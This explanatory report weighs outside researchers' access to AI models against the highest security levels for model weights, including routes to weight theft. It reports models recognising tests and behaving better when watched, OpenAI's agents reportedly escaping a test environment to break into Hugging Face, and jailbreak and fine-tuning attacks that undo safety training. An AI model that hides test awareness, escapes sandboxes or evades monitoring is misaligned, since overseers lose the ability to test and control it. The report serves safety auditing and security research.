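# Whether outside research access is compatible with the highest security levels for AI model weights

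## What are the weight security levels, and what counts as outside research access?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training, which encode its abilities. Companies that build the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret. Security specialists urge these companies to protect the weights against theft by the most capable states, while safety researchers urge them to let outsiders examine the models closely. It is unclear whether a company can do both for the same model.

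Suppose a company has trained a model but not yet released it, and a foreign intelligence service wants a copy of the weights. An interpretability researcher at an independent institute, who studies what happens inside models, asks to read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. She suspects that the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, and she wants to look for signs of this that don't appear in the model's text. The activations are computed only on the machines that run the model, which hold its weights. To give her access, the company has to open some path between her and the machines that the spies most want to reach.

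Both the researcher and the spies have real counterparts. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, asks companies to give outside evaluators the activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests. Its policy post, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), cites Anthropic's in-house analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. As for the spies, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of controls for the highest level of protection, lists mechanistic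 interpretability, which is roughly what the researcher does, alongside training and fine-tuning as work that needs direct access to the weights. It confines all such work to the most isolated part of the developer's network.

### Why a thief wants the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), singled out weights because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into a model. Reproducing the weights requires all of those inputs, but an attacker who steals them needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its parts), which might be inferable from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,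 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", which the thief can run or train further without doing their own research.

Once someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot take the copy back. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, which works as well as the original. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing about weights that developers release on purpose, noted that open release limits the capacity to monitor use and misuse. It added that how well legal take-down requests work depends partly on a model's size and use, since large and popular models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres. An intelligence service can use its own data centres and ignore the request. According to RAND, at least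 one leading model had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Stealing a model's weights is also cheap compared with developing the model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. RAND's ceiling for a standard operation by a leading state is $10 million, a fiftieth of the amount spent on the final runs. Its ceiling for a top-priority operation is $1 billion, which is more than the final runs cost but a fifth of OpenAI's research computing for the year. Developers' spending has since grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. RAND's figures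 exclude the infrastructure that a state has built up over decades, but the state has that infrastructure whether or not it tries to steal a given model.

Stolen weights have limited value because rivals will overtake the stolen model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the know-how to build the next one can be worth more. A company can also gain some of a stronger model's abilities without a break-in through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the stronger model's outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes six Chinese companies that drew billions of tokens out of American models this way, and reports much shorter development times and lower training costs as a result. Distillation produces only an imitation, however, while anyone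 who holds the weights has the model itself.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that level should stop. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the resources it lists are rough upper bounds.

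| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Who this covers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, and skilled groups on low-priority work | SL2: the system can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts. |
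| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3: the system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4: the system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
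| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access that a state has developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions. |

SL4 concerns routine state operations, of a size that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns operations against the few targets that such a state wants most. RAND says that a system at SL4 "can likely" thwart most of the operations in its category, but for SL5 it says only that somebody could plausibly claim this. Because both definitions cover "most" operations, neither level means that theft is impossible, and it would be unfair to reject outside access merely because it adds some risk. The test is whether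 access adds so much risk that the system no longer meets the definition.

The leading companies have not reached either level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews place both companies at or just below SL3. Its source is a December 2026 Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the matter. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The question of outside access at the top levels is therefore mostly about systems that companies have yet to build, which leaves some room to design the access in from the start.

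### How firm the scale is

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national-security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and the literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The list includes "organizationally approved access" under human intelligence, the same category as bribes and extortion.

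The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The reported scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a strict average. They guided the choice of defences, with measures against each vector first appearing at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which is part of why the upper levels require so much more. Further rounds of consultation settled the list of measures for each level, which RAND calls a benchmark.

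The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any claim that a research arrangement "breaks SL5" relies on similarly disputed expert judgements.

RAND also says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a security team may depart from them if it reaches the same protection by other means. They are meant to help a company, a government and an outside critic mean roughly the same thing by "secure against a state". An arrangement for outside researchers could violate a measure on the SL5 list and still leave the system able to stop the attackers that define SL5, or it could satisfy every measure and introduce a vulnerability the list doesn't cover. The definitions of the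 levels are therefore a better test than the lists of measures, though they are much harder to apply.

### How deep access goes

Here, an outside researcher is anyone who studies or tests a model without working for its developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a young field of such organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks. Governments also have their own institutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled how much is sufficient. Government institutes are not guaranteed access either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly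 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a case from September 2026, with no confirmed reason, so it is unclear whether security was a factor.

The usual scheme has three levels, set out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough, for example, to test safeguards by writing prompts meant to get around the model's refusals and recording which ones succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls this level of access typical of most current third-party evaluations.

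Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or limited control over them. The researcher may see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, see a selection of activations, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own data. An experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI probably used a minimal form of grey-box access. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which takes more than ordinary black-box access but does not require seeing the weights. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

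White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. Anthropic used this access on its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, to suppress the internal representations linked to awareness of testing. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more frequent. Apollo Research wants outside researchers to have equivalent tools.

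The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. Hurel and colleagues count a partial view of activations as grey-box access and a full view as white-box, so the level of the researcher in the opening case depends on how many activations she asks for. She will probably want to modify the model's internals as well as inspect them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that interpretability is among the areas of research that require the most access, often including both.

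Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that let an evaluator run some white-box analyses on the developer's machines without direct access to the parameters. The term "white-box access" covers both this arrangement and sending a researcher the weights on a hard drive, although the two carry very different risks of theft.

### Depth, numbers and freedom to publish

Outside research access varies in at least three ways that matter for security: how deep it goes, how many people have it, and how freely those people may publish what they find. A company can change each one separately, but arguments about access tend to treat them as one.

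Deep access to a model is often grouped with information about it. The top level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme combines white-box access with comprehensive information about the model, and in Hurel and colleagues' version that information includes the developer's security architecture. An auditor of the company's defences may need the security documents, but an interpretability researcher, who needs the model's activations, loses nothing if those documents are withheld.

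One of the sharpest disputes among RAND's experts was over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If the strict camp is right, outside researchers would compete for places with the engineers who keep the model running, and five visitors would take up a sixth of a list of thirty. But the dispute is about access to the weights themselves, and RAND adds that narrower and better-secured interfaces can ease the conflict considerably. A company might therefore admit many people to a shallow interface and very few to a deep one.

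Freedom to publish concerns what researchers may disclose after they have seen something. Anthropic planned to combine deep reading with restricted publication for its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, by showing some external reviewers passages it had cut from the public version and asking them whether the cuts were appropriate. A published paper is a poor way to steal weights, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, far more than a paper can hold. But a paper can spread know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe can escape in a brief conversation. Much of what companies gain from restricting publication is therefore protection for know-how, and the restrictions may do little to protect the weights. Publishing still poses some risk to the weights, since a paper could describe a weakness in the defences, and the data behind it must first leave the protected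 system.

The question is whether any combination of depth of access, number of researchers and freedom to publish is useful to outsiders and still leaves the system at SL4 or SL5. Some combinations are easy to judge. Black-box access to a model already on sale gives a researcher about what a paying customer has, so a system that can safely serve customers can safely serve her. If the company instead sends her a copy of the weights, her institute's computers become part of the system, and the weights are only as secure as those computers. The difficult cases lie in between, where a handful of outsiders, or several dozen, read and alter the internals of an unreleased model on the developer's own machines and then publish their results. The test in each case is whether a state's standard operation (for SL4) or top-priority operation (for SL5) would still usually fail with those researchers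 inside the system.

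## Which outside research needs the weights, and which does not?

All research on how a model behaves uses its weights in some way, but hardly any of it requires the researcher to have a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the access needed for ten techniques for testing a model, from standard question sets to the study of internal mechanisms. All ten work under what the paper calls de facto white-box access, which lets an outsider run any process on the model through an interface. It differs from full white-box access only in that the outsider cannot copy the parameters. Reviews of the training data, source code or development methods need information from the developer rather than deeper access to the model.

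The ten techniques still place very different demands on a developer. For some, the researcher only sends text to the model and receives text back, as any customer does. Others require running the researcher's own code on the machines that hold the weights, and a few produce far larger volumes of data than text.

### What each kind of research computes

In a capability test, the researcher gives the model tasks and scores its answers. The model generates text as usual, and the researcher receives only that text. Charnock and colleagues would add three things that still count as black-box access: a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw written reasoning, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. With these, the researcher can distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to. The researcher can get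 a steadier estimate from fewer samples by also seeing the probabilities of possible answers, which is a small step into grey-box access.

Jailbreak tests, which try to get past the model's refusals, need only this when people write the prompts by hand. Automated versions try many variations of a prompt and keep whichever work best.

Gradient-based attacks replace this trial and error with calculation. The gradients measure how a small change in the input, not in a weight, would change some score, such as the probability that the model starts to comply with a harmful request. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the algorithm uses the gradients to shortlist promising word swaps, tries them on the model, and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think that neither human intuition nor black-box search would be likely to find them. The search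 uses the model's gradients at every step, so it is best run where the weights are stored. Only the winning prompt and the model's reply have to leave afterward.

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test whether safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it. The researcher supplies examples, the developer's machines adjust the weights to fit them, and she then tests the altered model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures. The altered weights are as useful to a thief as the originals, but they never need to leave the developer's machines. If the researcher only supplies data, the developer can run its own training code, a service OpenAI has sold. If she wants to change the rule by which the model learns, her code also has to run on those machines.

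Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the model from its activations, for example whether a reply is a lie. Bucknall and Trager point out that the researcher may not have to see the activations to do this. The probe can run inside the protected system and return only its scores.

Researchers can also edit activations while the model runs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including steering and patching. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards caution or some other trait. Patching copies activations from one run into another to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour. Editing activations does not always require reading them. A researcher can set some of them to zero without knowing their previous values,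 because the result she needs is the change in the model's behaviour.

These descriptions assume that the researcher knows what she is looking for. Much interpretability work is exploratory and can involve very large amounts of data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can more easily interpret, are trained on an enormous number of activations. If one layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations for a billion tokens would fill 20 terabytes, more than many models' weights. This kind of work has to be done where the weights are, over long sessions, with code that the researcher keeps changing.

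### The case against relying on black-box tests

Most outside testing uses only the shallowest of these methods. Casper and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit, and later proposals for deeper access mostly build on their paper.

The main limit of black-box testing is that it can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. A test that finds nothing shows only that its particular inputs did not trigger a failure, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The problem is worst for rare failures such as backdoors, where a model behaves normally until it meets a specific trigger. Black-box testers also cannot examine the model separately from its filters, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because its explanations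 tend not to match how it reached its answer.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. She can compare examples of its answers with black-box access, but access to activations lets her train a classifier to tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier she trains can do this, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of examples, though not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

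Deeper access allows more kinds of test, but the argument does not establish how much more an auditor would find. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks are competitive on language models and that some of the most effective ones came from people writing prompts. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum and stress that it works for any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible because a necessary minimum may not be sufficient, and Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

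Charnock and colleagues apply the argument to tests for dangerous capabilities, where the most serious error is to miss an ability the model has. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when a release decision depends on the result. They consider grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning and output probabilities, "clearly within reach" for companies today. Only white-box access includes activations, and they report that no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026. Much of the evidence that white-box methods find more therefore comes from models with public weights.

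Charnock and colleagues also point to a shortage of time. They read the European Union's code of practice as calling for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. More time would improve the tests without giving evaluators more access to the weights.

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described "a solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also noted a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

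### How much does deeper access add?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's depth of access to the model, number of queries, and size, and compared how well the auditors did at three tasks.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger auditors, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the auditor was estimating a difference between average outputs, which can be measured from outside the classifier.

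Another task was to catch a cheating developer, who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the auditors stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the raw score and the hidden layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 in total, averaged over the query budgets.

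The task closest to current safety research was detecting lies in answers to true-or-false questions from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

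Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers per layer. For one layer, 3,000 transcripts produce 768,000 numbers, or about three megabytes at four bytes each. If this result holds more widely, a researcher could get most of the benefit of white-box access for lie detection from a very small file of activations from one layer.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. With full access and all the data, the auditors scored an average of 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. They did no better than guessing on one new type, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. Seeing more layers sometimes made this worse, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the lies in their training data. A researcher who wants to detect real deception would probably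 have to return to build new probes as new kinds of deception appear, so a single small export would not be enough.

The experiment also covered only activations, so it doesn't show how valuable gradients, fine-tuning or editing would be. A false answer to a factual question is visible in the text, but a model's unspoken awareness of being tested may not be, so these results may overstate how well text-only testing would detect that awareness. They do suggest that demands for "white-box access" are often too broad, and that developers should ask which activations researchers need, how many and in what form.

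### What the strongest audits require

An auditor has to research the model and also decide how far to believe the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
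|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with output probabilities, for weeks to a few months | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring, for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
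| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus inspection of weights, hardware and sites at short notice | Evasion techniques unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-4 is for situations in which the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards, in which each side wants proof that the other complies. Several independently chosen teams would have full access to the organisation. They would inspect weights and training data, make unannounced visits, and take some hardware apart to look for tampering.

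This puts the strongest assurance in conflict with the strongest security. Governments would want an AAL-4 audit for models with dangerous or strategically decisive abilities. Those abilities would also make the models' weights a top target for foreign intelligence services, and SL5 protection would be meant for the same models. Besides deep access, AAL-4 calls for access at short notice, by many people, and with detailed knowledge of the company's systems, all of which a security team would want to restrict.

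The conflict is less pressing at the levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for the near term. It proposes AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a goal for the most advanced, and neither requires white-box access. Outsiders often have less access than AAL-1 offers. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, and they could not query the main model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate. Developers could allow outsiders to query models and examine live systems without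 giving them a copy of the weights.

An interface is also less useful when the developer might be deceptive. A researcher who trusts the developer can send in her code and accept the results, but an auditor who does not trust the developer cannot tell from the results alone whether the code ran on the right model. She needs to be on site or to have proof from the hardware itself. The arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, in which researchers send in code and the parameters stay where they are, would therefore serve most scientific work on a model much better than it would serve an AAL-4 audit.

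### Can researchers use open-weight models instead?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it with full white-box access, at no risk to a closed developer's weights. Of the 66 safety papers from 2020 to 2023 that Bucknall and Trager analysed, 22 relied on open-source models. But they found that some projects could not be done on open models, because the behaviour being studied appeared only in the largest closed models. Seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed raised the problem of abilities that smaller models lack.

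That objection has weakened as open models have improved. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An ability that researchers can study only in closed models today may well appear in open-weight models in three to six months.

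Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay for hacking, one of the abilities that evaluators most want to test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. If the private tests are the better guide, public benchmarks understate the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released. Those unreleased models most need both protection and scrutiny, and an evaluator who waits months for an open equivalent will be too late to influence the decision to release them.

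Methods transfer best from open models to closed ones. Researchers can develop probes, attack algorithms and editing tools on an open model and then apply them elsewhere. Some attacks also carry over directly. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had built using gradients from open models. General lessons can transfer too, such as the finding that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training.

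Numerical results transfer less well, even among open models. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, an auditor that saw only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. More data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers on Mistral's model, but not on average across models. Someone who had studied only Mistral's model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much access auditors need.

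A claim about one particular closed model cannot be checked on another model. Anthropic, for example, reports a figure of 6.5% for Claude Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of being tested. If a researcher applied the same method to Kimi K3.1 Pro and found a rate of 2% or 20%, neither result would show whether Anthropic's figure is right. The rate depends on the weights that one training process produced, and a backdoor in one model likewise need not exist in another. Even two models from the same company can differ in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against "portfolio blindness", where an auditor approves a company's best-known system and misses a riskier version used internally.

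Open models are therefore more useful for preparing tests than as substitutes for the protected model. Casper and colleagues discuss a scheme in which auditors get full access to a mock version of a model, write their tests on it, and then submit the finished code to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve as the mock. This would shorten the time outsiders spend near the protected weights and let the developer read the code before running it. But a developer who reads a test in advance can also prepare for it.

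The table below gives the minimum access each type of research needs. It assumes the researcher trusts the developer to run her work on the right model, except in the row on audits.

| Research type | Least access needed | What runs beside the weights | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing general methods | An open-weight model | Nothing on the closed developer's machines | Nothing from the closed developer |
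| Capability tests | Black-box, ideally with refusals and filters removed | Ordinary text generation | Answers or scores |
| Jailbreak tests by hand | Black-box | Ordinary text generation | Replies |
| Fine-tuning on the researcher's data | Grey-box | The developer's training code | Replies of the altered model |
| Fine-tuning with a custom learning rule | White-box through an interface | The researcher's training code | Replies of the altered model |
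| Gradient-based attacks | White-box through an interface | A search that uses gradients | Successful prompts and the replies to them |
| Probing for a known property | Grey-box: activations from one or a few layers | A probe, or code that compresses activations | Probe scores, or a few megabytes of compressed activations |
| Editing internals | White-box through an interface | The model with the researcher's changes applied | Changes in behaviour |
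| Exploratory interpretability | White-box, over long sessions | The researcher's own code, often revised | Selected findings; raw activations can run to terabytes |
| Audit of a developer who may cheat (AAL-4) | White-box, with inspection of weights, hardware and sites | Checks that the developer cannot tamper with | The auditors' conclusions and enough evidence to support them |

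## How does outside access make weight theft easier?

An attacker can steal weights by reaching a machine that holds them and getting the data out, or can rebuild all or part of the model from its outputs. Outside research access can help with each of these steps. A researcher's login may give an attacker a route towards the protected machines, stolen data might leave by the same path as her results, and her transcripts record the model's answers, which an attacker could use to rebuild it.

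Most of the attack vectors on RAND's list work just as well against a company that admits no outsiders, but outside access can open or widen seven routes to theft.

### Copying the weights directly

Weight theft is simplest when a developer gives outsiders the weight file. Meta did this in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it distributed to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In an opinion piece on secure rooms for AI audits, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish date the leak to a week after the announcement and mention speculation that it was deliberate, without endorsing it. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protections. Either way, nobody had to break into Meta, because any recipient could pass the file on.

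In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral leaked. According to Volkov and colleagues, Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies so they could develop applications, and an employee of one of them leaked it.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither case was a leak from an audit, but they treat both as relevant because an auditor who receives the weights poses the same problem as a business partner who does. They seem right about the mechanism, but two leaks are little evidence of how often recipients leak, since nobody has counted the models that companies shared without incident. The count of leaks is also unreliable. Both models became public, whereas an intelligence service that copied a file from a partner's computer would keep quiet about it.

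A developer can prevent thieves from stealing researchers' copies of the weights by not sending any. This would limit research little, since all ten of the testing techniques that Casper and colleagues list work without a copy. A smaller risk remains if a researcher's account on the developer's machines can read the weight file. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights, so the developer can place an interface between users and the weights that makes copying them harder.

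### Stolen credentials

A thief who steals a researcher's credential, such as a password or digital token, gains the same access as the researcher. Black-box access lets the thief query the model, while an account in a research enclave lets the thief run code in the same environment as the weights. The thief may then find a flaw that extends the account's permissions.

Hurel and colleagues illustrate this with a theft that Google reported in August 2025. The attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by the company Salesloft, which many businesses had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to export large volumes of data. According to Salesloft, they were looking for more credentials, including keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud. A small evaluation institute with a standing connection to an AI company could give attackers a similar way in.

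In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, which were to use it to improve their security. The group reportedly combined the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic, with a guess about the model's online location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The guess reportedly relied on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

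The evidence for the break-in is fairly good. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. Its spokesperson said the incident had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

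None of these reports says that the group copied any weights. Its members could use the model as an approved customer could, so the case is better evidence about restricted black-box access than about weight theft. But it does show how an attacker can combine a contractor's login, a predictable web address and data from an older breach at another company, each of which might look minor to the people responsible for it.

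Keeping researchers out would not remove the risk from third parties. In October 2026, outside researchers at Cathedral ran a test in which AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through ordinary third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the test reached sales, personnel and IT data, but that Anthropic said it had not reached source code or model weights. A company needs strong separation between its business systems and its weights whether or not it admits evaluators.

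### Access that outlives its purpose

A company may leave an outside researcher's account active for months after the study ends. By then the researcher may have changed jobs, and nobody is watching the account because nobody expects it to be used. An attacker who finds the credential can get in through an account that no longer has a legitimate use.

Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence and consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Their real-world example is weak. An Anthropic contractor misconfigured a folder of instructions for its workers and left it open to the public, but nobody found evidence of malicious use. The Mythos case may be a better example, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when the story appeared.

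Automatic expiry dates for accounts are an easy remedy, but they don't address a copy of the weights that a researcher has already taken or undo changes she made to the system while her account was valid, such as a hidden way back in.

### A recruited or coerced researcher

A spy can approach an outside researcher directly. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, and placing an agent as a job candidate. An agent could apply to an evaluation institute as easily as to an AI company. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible many non-digital attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

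Employees pose this risk too. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage. He allegedly stole information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models, not model weights. Outsiders differ mainly in that the developer did not choose them and has less control over their working lives. Vetting can partly make up for this.

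A recruited researcher's access determines what she can steal. If her interface returns only a probe's scores, she can hand over those scores and whatever she has learned about the defences. If she works at the developer's site, she can also carry in equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The on-site hardware inspections in the strictest audits would therefore need precautions that remote testing does not.

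### Hostile code submitted as an experiment

With white-box access through an interface, the researcher's code usually runs on machines that hold the weights. A program that looks like an experiment could also search for flaws in the surrounding software, or hide data in the results that the system allows out. If the experiment is allowed to read the weights, it could hide them in its results without breaking into anything, though the amount it could leak depends on how much data the developer allows out.

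A researcher may unknowingly submit code that helps an attacker steal the weights, and vetting her would not prevent this. Machine-learning programs rely on software that other people write, and RAND lists tampering with this supply chain as an attack vector. An attacker could also infect her laptop and alter her code before she submits it.

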